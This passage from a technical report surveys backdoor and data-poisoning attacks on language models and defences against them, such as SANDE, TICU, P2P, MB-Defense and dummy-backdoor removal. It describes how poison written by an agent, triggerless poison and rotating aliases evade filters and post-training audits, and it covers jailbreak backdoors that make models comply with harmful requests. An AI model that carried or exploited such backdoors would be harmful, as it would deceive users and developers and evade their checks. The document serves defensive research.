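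GraCeFul failed in four of the nine cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues blame its sensitivity to noise and its assumption that there is only one trigger. The single-trigger assumption fits the pattern fairly well, since the first two attacks used three triggers each and the last used a single sentence structure. But it can't fully explain the failures, because GraCeFul caught all the interjection poison in WMT18. Translations are also longer than answers to factual questions, so the malicious phrase makes up less of the response. Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed a rival method and had little reason to tune GraCeFul, but its near-perfect results don't carry over to every generation task.

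RFTC suits fewer tasks. A text has a limited number of good translations, so a clean translation usually overlaps with the reference model's. But two good poems on the same subject may share hardly any phrases, so the first stage would flag most clean poems too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging open-ended responses remains a problem.

### Poison written by a language model

In the tests of all three filters, the malicious part of the response was fixed text, but attackers can now use a language model to write each poisoned sample separately.

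In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that generates poisoned samples. It chooses a natural phrase as the trigger, writes prompts and responses around it, then checks the samples and revises any that sound odd. In one task, the trigger is "fast food" and the response must recommend McDonald's. In another, the model responds to certain questions about AI companies by stating that McDonald's is one. An attack with 100 poisoned samples took about 21 minutes, including fine-tuning, and cost about two cents in fees for the agent's language model.

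GPT-4, used as a judge, recognised nearly all of the poisoned prompts that contained inserted rare words and 40–70% of those from two subtler attacks, but only 5–8% of the agent's. The agent's trigger is an ordinary phrase in an ordinary question, so it defeats filters that look for strange text.

Li, Li and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors from Llama-3.1-8B after training it on 200 poisoned samples and 1,000 clean ones. They used further fine-tuning, pruning, CleanGen and CROW, which regularises the model's internal layers. The ASR remained at 71–90% for the fast-food task and 69–93% for the false claim. The fast-food figure is harder to interpret than the false-claim figure, because an unpoisoned model would also name McDonald's in many answers about fast food. Handcrafted triggers also mostly survived these defences, so the agent's main advantage was avoiding detection.

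They didn't test a filter based on gradients or clustering. The agent's responses all mention the same company but have no sentence in common, which should make them harder to group than responses that end with the same link.

### Poison without a trigger

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) removes the trigger as well. The attacker picks a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and makes the model work a chosen subject into its output whenever it performs that task. This attack isn't strictly a backdoor by this report's definition, but it tests the same filters. GPT-4o writes the poisoned responses, and a second model scores how naturally the subject fits in.

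Twelve models with 2 to 32 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. On the poem task, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 39% over 16 versions of the attack. With the version that worked best for each model, it exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12. On average, the chosen subject appeared in under 0.5% of responses to other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

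The subject can be a fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as a year. In the year attack, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, yet the models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their output hadn't appeared in the poison, so they had learned a rule. A filter that searches for one repeated phrase would find little in such data. But the attack worked poorly with categories of people's names, and asking for 1,000 words instead of 100 cut the average ASR from 34% to 11% when the subject was a fixed word mentioned once.

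Sun, Suri and colleagues tested no filters, but the gradient formula gives some idea of how well they would work. A poisoned example has about 300 tokens. Even if it mentions Guatemala five times, the name accounts for perhaps 15 tokens, whereas the planted text made up more than half of a response in GraCeFul's tests. Most of the gradient would therefore come from the rest of the poem, which is ordinary. A clustering filter might still isolate the ten poisoned examples, but only because the benchmark's clean data contains no examples of the target task. An attacker could remove that difference by mixing them with clean poems, and the filter might also isolate ten harmless poems in a clean dataset.

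### Checking the model after fine-tuning

If a filter misses such poison, the developer can still examine the fine-tuned model. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compare it with its base model, without using the training data. They first rank 141 types of task by how much the two models' next-token predictions differ. For the top three, they sample 90 responses and look for strings that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

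The audit was tested on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In 53 of them, the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time, and the audit named the right task for 45 of those. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. A method that tries to reconstruct triggers flagged none of the 18 poisoned models it was tried on, as expected, because they had no trigger to find.

This audit also worked less well when the poison varied. Given the right task, it detected 47 of 72 models with a fixed word or sentence but only 17 of 36 with a category. Twelve of those 17 reached the threshold only because other words recurred in the poisoned training responses, such as "shiny" in one model trained to mention Central American countries. An attacker who rotated the subject through five aliases kept the ASR above 60% and evaded the audit, because no single alias appeared often enough.

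The audit also can work only if the target task is among its 141 candidates, and ordinary fine-tuning can hide that task. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea spread the clean training data over 40 or 100 types of task instead of 20, the audit gave correct reports for at most two of 12 models, down from eight. Checking the top ten tasks instead of the top three brought the number back to eight, but generating the responses took more than three times as long.

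## Can a language model be trained so that the backdoor does not last?

A developer who can't filter out all the poisoned samples can still train on the data and then try to undo the backdoor. Gradient ascent is the most direct method, but it is harder to apply to part of a generated response than to a class label.

### What does ascent do to a whole response?

Ascent needs examples of the behaviour it should remove, so the defender must have found some poisoned samples or know the trigger. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, describe a problem that remains even then. Let $x^t$ be a prompt with the trigger, $r$ a malicious phrase at the start of the response, and $y$ the correct answer after it. The log-probability of the response has two parts:

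$$\log \Pr(r,y\mid x^t) = \log \Pr(r\mid x^t) + \log \Pr(y\mid x^t,r)$$

Gradient ascent on the response weakens both the backdoor and the model's ability to answer the question, which the developer wants to keep.

Gradient ascent also acts mostly on the second part, because its effect is weak at first on tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, such as those in a well-learned malicious phrase.

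Applying ascent to the malicious phrase alone would avoid this, but it doesn't teach the model what to write instead. The model might switch to a different insult, much as a classifier's trigger can shift to another class, or it might produce nonsense if ascent runs too long.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found that several practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of various types of poison, and concluded that such methods currently offer little benefit over retraining. But retraining may not work either. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that a defender often identifies only some of the poison, and the rest brings the backdoor back when the model is retrained. ABL's image experiments showed the same problem when the defender discarded only 1% of the data.

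### Training the model to ignore the trigger

In November 2026, Chapagain and colleagues proposed a replacement for ascent called trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU). To prevent trigger shifting, TICU takes a clean text $x$, makes a copy $x^t$ with the trigger, and trains the model to treat the two alike. It minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t))+\mathrm{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big] + \lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big] + \lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_b\rVert^2$$

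The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The third term similarly measures how far apart the internal representations $h$ are. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ close to those of the backdoored model, $\theta_b$.

The clean loss is essential, because a model that always predicted the attacker's class would also treat both texts alike. Removing the weight penalty also weakened the defence in one test with the language model Qwen2, where the trigger flipped 41% of texts to the target class instead of 9%.

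If the KL divergence between the two predictions is at most $\epsilon$, the trigger can shift at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ of the probability from some classes to others. For a divergence of 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. This limit is guaranteed only for text and triggers where the divergence is that small, so it may not hold for a trigger missing from the training pairs.

The defender must therefore estimate the trigger first. Chapagain and colleagues use the clustering method CUBE to find suspect samples, then look for words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common among them. They don't report how accurate this detection was.

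The evaluation of TICU covered five models, three text-classification datasets and three attacks, for 45 combinations in all. The main measure was how close a model's accuracy on triggered text came to that of a model retrained on clean data only. TICU came closer than the strongest rival method in 30 of the 45 cases. In one of these, with Llama-2 on film reviews and a sentence-structure trigger, the gap was 0.4 percentage points for TICU and 12.1 for the rival.

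The strongest competing method was always either robust gradient ascent, which limits how probability moves to other classes, or negative preference optimisation, which treats the triggered output as a response to avoid. Both are more stable than plain gradient ascent, so the comparison doesn't show how much TICU improves on plain ascent.

TICU also did worse on a more familiar measure, the share of texts flipped to the attacker's class. Its share was lower than the rival's in only 17 of the 45 cases. With Mistral on news articles and the sentence-structure trigger, the share was 69% for both methods. Chapagain and colleagues tested only classification and leave text generation to future work.

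### Overwriting the backdoor with SANDE

Li, Chen and colleagues designed their method for generated text. If the defender knows the trigger, they can add it to ordinary prompts, pair those prompts with the correct answers and fine-tune normally. This minimises

$$-\sum \log \Pr(y\mid x^t)$$

Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) uses gradient descent, so it converges on its own, and it trains the model on what to write when the trigger appears. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that OSFT harms a model's usefulness much less than gradient ascent does. This is plausible, but the main experiments in *Simulate and Eliminate* don't include gradient ascent.

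If the trigger is unknown, their full method, SANDE, builds a substitute in two stages:

1. **Simulate.** SANDE freezes the backdoored model and puts a few adjustable vectors, called a parrot prompt, in front of ordinary prompts. It tunes the vectors until they make the model produce the malicious phrase.
2. **Eliminate.** It freezes the parrot prompt and applies OSFT to the model, with the parrot prompt in place of the real trigger.

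To do this, the defender must know the malicious phrase, or at least its first token. The researchers argue that a strange response is easier to notice than a hidden trigger. But a developer who has only the finished model won't see that response until someone uses the trigger. A developer with the training data could find the phrase there, but might then be able to use it to filter out the poisoned samples directly.

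To test SANDE, Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B on two instruction datasets after poisoning 5% of the samples. The trigger "Current year 2023" made the model begin its response with "You are stupid". They then used 10,000 samples from the original dataset to remove the backdoor. The table gives the range across the four combinations of model and dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

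| Method | What the defender needs to know or have | ASR | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.97–100% | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Clean data | 94.9–99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| OSFT | The trigger | 0–0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| SANDE | The malicious phrase | 0–0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| SANDE, first token only | The first token of the phrase | 0–0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |
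| Fine-mixing | A clean copy of the pretrained model | 0% | −3.3 to −1.1 |

When the defender knew less about the attack, the attack success rate (ASR) changed little, but the model's score on the knowledge test fell further. SANDE also worked when the backdoor produced one of several insults at random.

SANDE assumes that the malicious text comes first in the response, as it does in all of these backdoors. This excludes backdoors that add a link at the end of an answer or an unsafe condition in the middle of a program. A backdoor that gives a different wrong answer to each question would leave no common phrase for building the parrot prompt.

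In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to recover the real trigger by training the poisoned model to name it. They ask the model to propose a trigger, add the proposal to ten prompts and measure how often it produces the bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning then rewards short proposals that work. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose abruptly within a few training steps. Fine-tuning on the recovered triggers with harmless responses reduced ASR by an average of 73%. This method doesn't need a fixed phrase, but the defender must know what kind of behaviour the attacker wants in order to score the proposals.

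### P2P gives the model a second set of answers

Some defenders plant a trigger of their own, as PDB does for image classifiers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P* (short for "poison-to-poison"), adapt this idea to language models. For a sentiment classifier with labels 0 and 1, the defender:

1. adds a harmless trigger phrase to 20–30% of the training samples and changes their labels to 2 and 3, where 2 means the same as 0 and 3 the same as 1;
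2. fine-tunes the model on the original and the altered samples;
3. adds the harmless phrase to every input once the model is in use, and reads 2 as 0 and 3 as 1.

The attacker's trigger pushes the model towards, say, label 0, while the defender's phrase pushes it towards label 2 or 3. The attack fails if the defender's phrase has the stronger effect. Text generation has no spare labels, so P2P trains the model to put a fixed prefix before the correct response. This seems a weaker barrier in principle, since the model could write the prefix and then the malicious text.

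P2P still worked well on mathematical problems, where the attack made the model answer 0.1. With Qwen-3 and five attacks, the ASR fell from 91–94% to at most 0.8%, and accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +3.5 percentage points. On news classification, the ASR fell from 92–99% to at most 2%. P2P worked less well on customer reviews, where the ASR was still up to 20%.

P2P doesn't remove the attacker's backdoor, which may still work if someone leaves out the harmless phrase. The samples that receive the phrase should also be clean. If some carry the attacker's trigger and a false label, step 1 translates the false label too, and the model can learn the attack with the new labels. Zhao, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these samples may pose a security risk.

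### MB-Defense merges the triggers, then breaks the link

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) plant several triggers and later remove them. In the first stage of their method, MB-Defense, they replace 4% of the training data with samples containing one of four short tokens, such as "mn" or "bb". Each token has its own meaningless response, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". The model learns these backdoors alongside the attacker's.

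The second stage uses 128 clean samples, few enough to check by hand. The defender adds each planted trigger to each sample and fine-tunes the model to make the correct response more likely than the meaningless one. This part of the loss levels off once the correct response is much more likely, so it then has little further effect on the model, unlike gradient ascent.

Kim and Lee expect the model to handle all the triggers in a partly shared way, so that breaking the planted backdoors also breaks the attacker's. They found some evidence of this after the first stage. The planted triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the meaningless responses. The changes that the triggers caused in the model's internal state also partly overlapped. On average, the two main directions of change for one side's triggers accounted for 25–37% of the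 change caused by the other side's, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

MB-Defense was tested on models trained on an instruction dataset, 20% of which was poisoned with one of four triggers. The triggers made the model either insult the user or refuse to help. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence was between 36% and 96%. MB-Defense reduced it to at most 3.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean samples often left it above 80%. The share of instructions followed correctly was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower in the defended models than in models trained on clean data.

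The number of planted triggers turned out to matter a great deal. The table shows the ASR for Qwen3-1.7B with the insulting behaviour.

| Planted triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewriting by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six triggers, the model learns a general rule to respond specially to anything odd in a prompt. If so, the first stage strengthens the attacker's backdoor, and the second stage fails to undo it. A real defender couldn't make this table without knowing the attacker's trigger, and four may not be the right number for another model or dataset.

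### Planting and removing a dummy backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, from June 2026, uses a single planted trigger but gives it the same aim as the attack. The main experiments concern a jailbreak, in which the attacker's trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The defender prepares three datasets:

- The dummy dataset pairs harmful requests containing a known trigger, "BadMagic", with harmful responses.
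- The safe dataset pairs harmful requests without a trigger with refusals, so that fine-tuning doesn't weaken the model's ordinary safeguards.
- The removal dataset pairs harmful requests containing "BadMagic" with refusals.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on the untrusted data together with the dummy and safe datasets, which plants both the attacker's backdoor and the dummy one. The defender then removes the dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the model again on the removal dataset, without using the attacker's trigger.

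The method depends on the two backdoors working in a similar way inside the model. To check this, the researchers measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations $h_\ell$, the numbers that layer $\ell$ computes:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They compared the directions of these average changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8–1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6–0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean style.

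Both triggers produce harmful responses, so the similarity could just reflect similar output. To check this, the researchers compared them with an adversarial suffix, a string that gets harmful responses from a model without any backdoor. In 16 cases where all three methods produced nearly the same text, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. That supports a shared mechanism, though 16 cases is a small sample.

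The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the attacker's trigger before and after the removal stage. The training data contained 20,000 clean samples and 200 poisoned ones, and the dummy and removal datasets had 200 samples each.

| Attacker's trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 76.8% → 1.0% | 81.8% → 2.0% | 80.8% → 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 89.9% → 2.0% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 83.8% → 1.0% |
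| Sentence structure | 69.7% → 0% | 70.7% → 1.0% | 51.5% → 0% |

General helpfulness scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The method also worked on larger Qwen models and against three attacker triggers at once. Each result comes from a single run on 99 harmful requests, so 1% means one request.

In a related test on finished models, fine-tuning Llama on refusals without a trigger left attack success rates of 24–88%. The "BadMagic" examples therefore help, but the defender may not have to plant the dummy first. Training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain an odd string might be enough. A run that skipped the planting would settle this.

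The defender must also know the attacker's aim. When the researchers planted a dummy that made the model insult the user, removing it was much less effective against a jailbreak. The ASR fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral. They suggest planting several dummies with different aims, but the possible aims are practically unlimited.

### Does removing one backdoor weaken another?

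*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea behind these defences by planting eight backdoors in one model and removing one at a time. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capital or small letters, and two produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

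Each backdoor came from training on about 500 poisoned texts. The training to remove it used about 200 texts in which the trigger came before an ordinary continuation. Training for equally long on clean text alone didn't weaken any backdoor.

The effect on other backdoors varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The two fixed-phrase backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their ASR stayed near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. In Gaperon, a model whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during its original training, removing either one also removed the other.

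To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every part of the model's activations. They then compared two removals, $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{c}\left|\bar d_i^{\,(c)} - \bar d_j^{\,(c)}\right|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{\,(c)}$ is the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $c$ when the prompt contains the trigger of the backdoor under study. A small distance means that the two removals change the same parts of the model by similar amounts. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed the model in much the same way as removing the other directly. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 (1 means identical rankings) for the Llama and Qwen models.

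A defender can't use the measure to predict whether a dummy will work, because calculating it requires removing the unknown backdoor directly. Many of the data points behind the correlation are also steps from the same training runs, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than its size suggests.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore sequences of unusual words, because all eight triggers had that form. That can't be the full explanation, since the "BOB" and "ALICE" triggers had the same form and mostly kept working. What the backdoor does also matters, which is consistent with the failure of the insulting dummy against a jailbreak.

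If a backdoor prints a fixed phrase, a defender may need to know the actual words, as with SANDE, and not just the attack's aim. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports that its method removed a backdoor that added "You are stupid" to responses, but the dummy used the same phrase. Removing "BOB" and removing "ALICE" didn't affect each other equally, even though both backdoors print a fixed sentence.

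MB-Defense is harder to reconcile with these findings. Its meaningless responses have nothing in common with insults or refusals, yet removing them worked against attacks that produce either. This may be because its planted backdoors and the attacks all affected ordinary instructions, whereas a jailbreak also has to overcome the model's training to refuse. Using several triggers with unrelated responses may also discourage the model from reacting to odd input in general, although the results with six triggers show that using several can backfire.

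An attacker who knows about these defences could look for a backdoor that changes the model in an unusual way. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* and Bouger and colleagues mention this possibility, but neither tests it.
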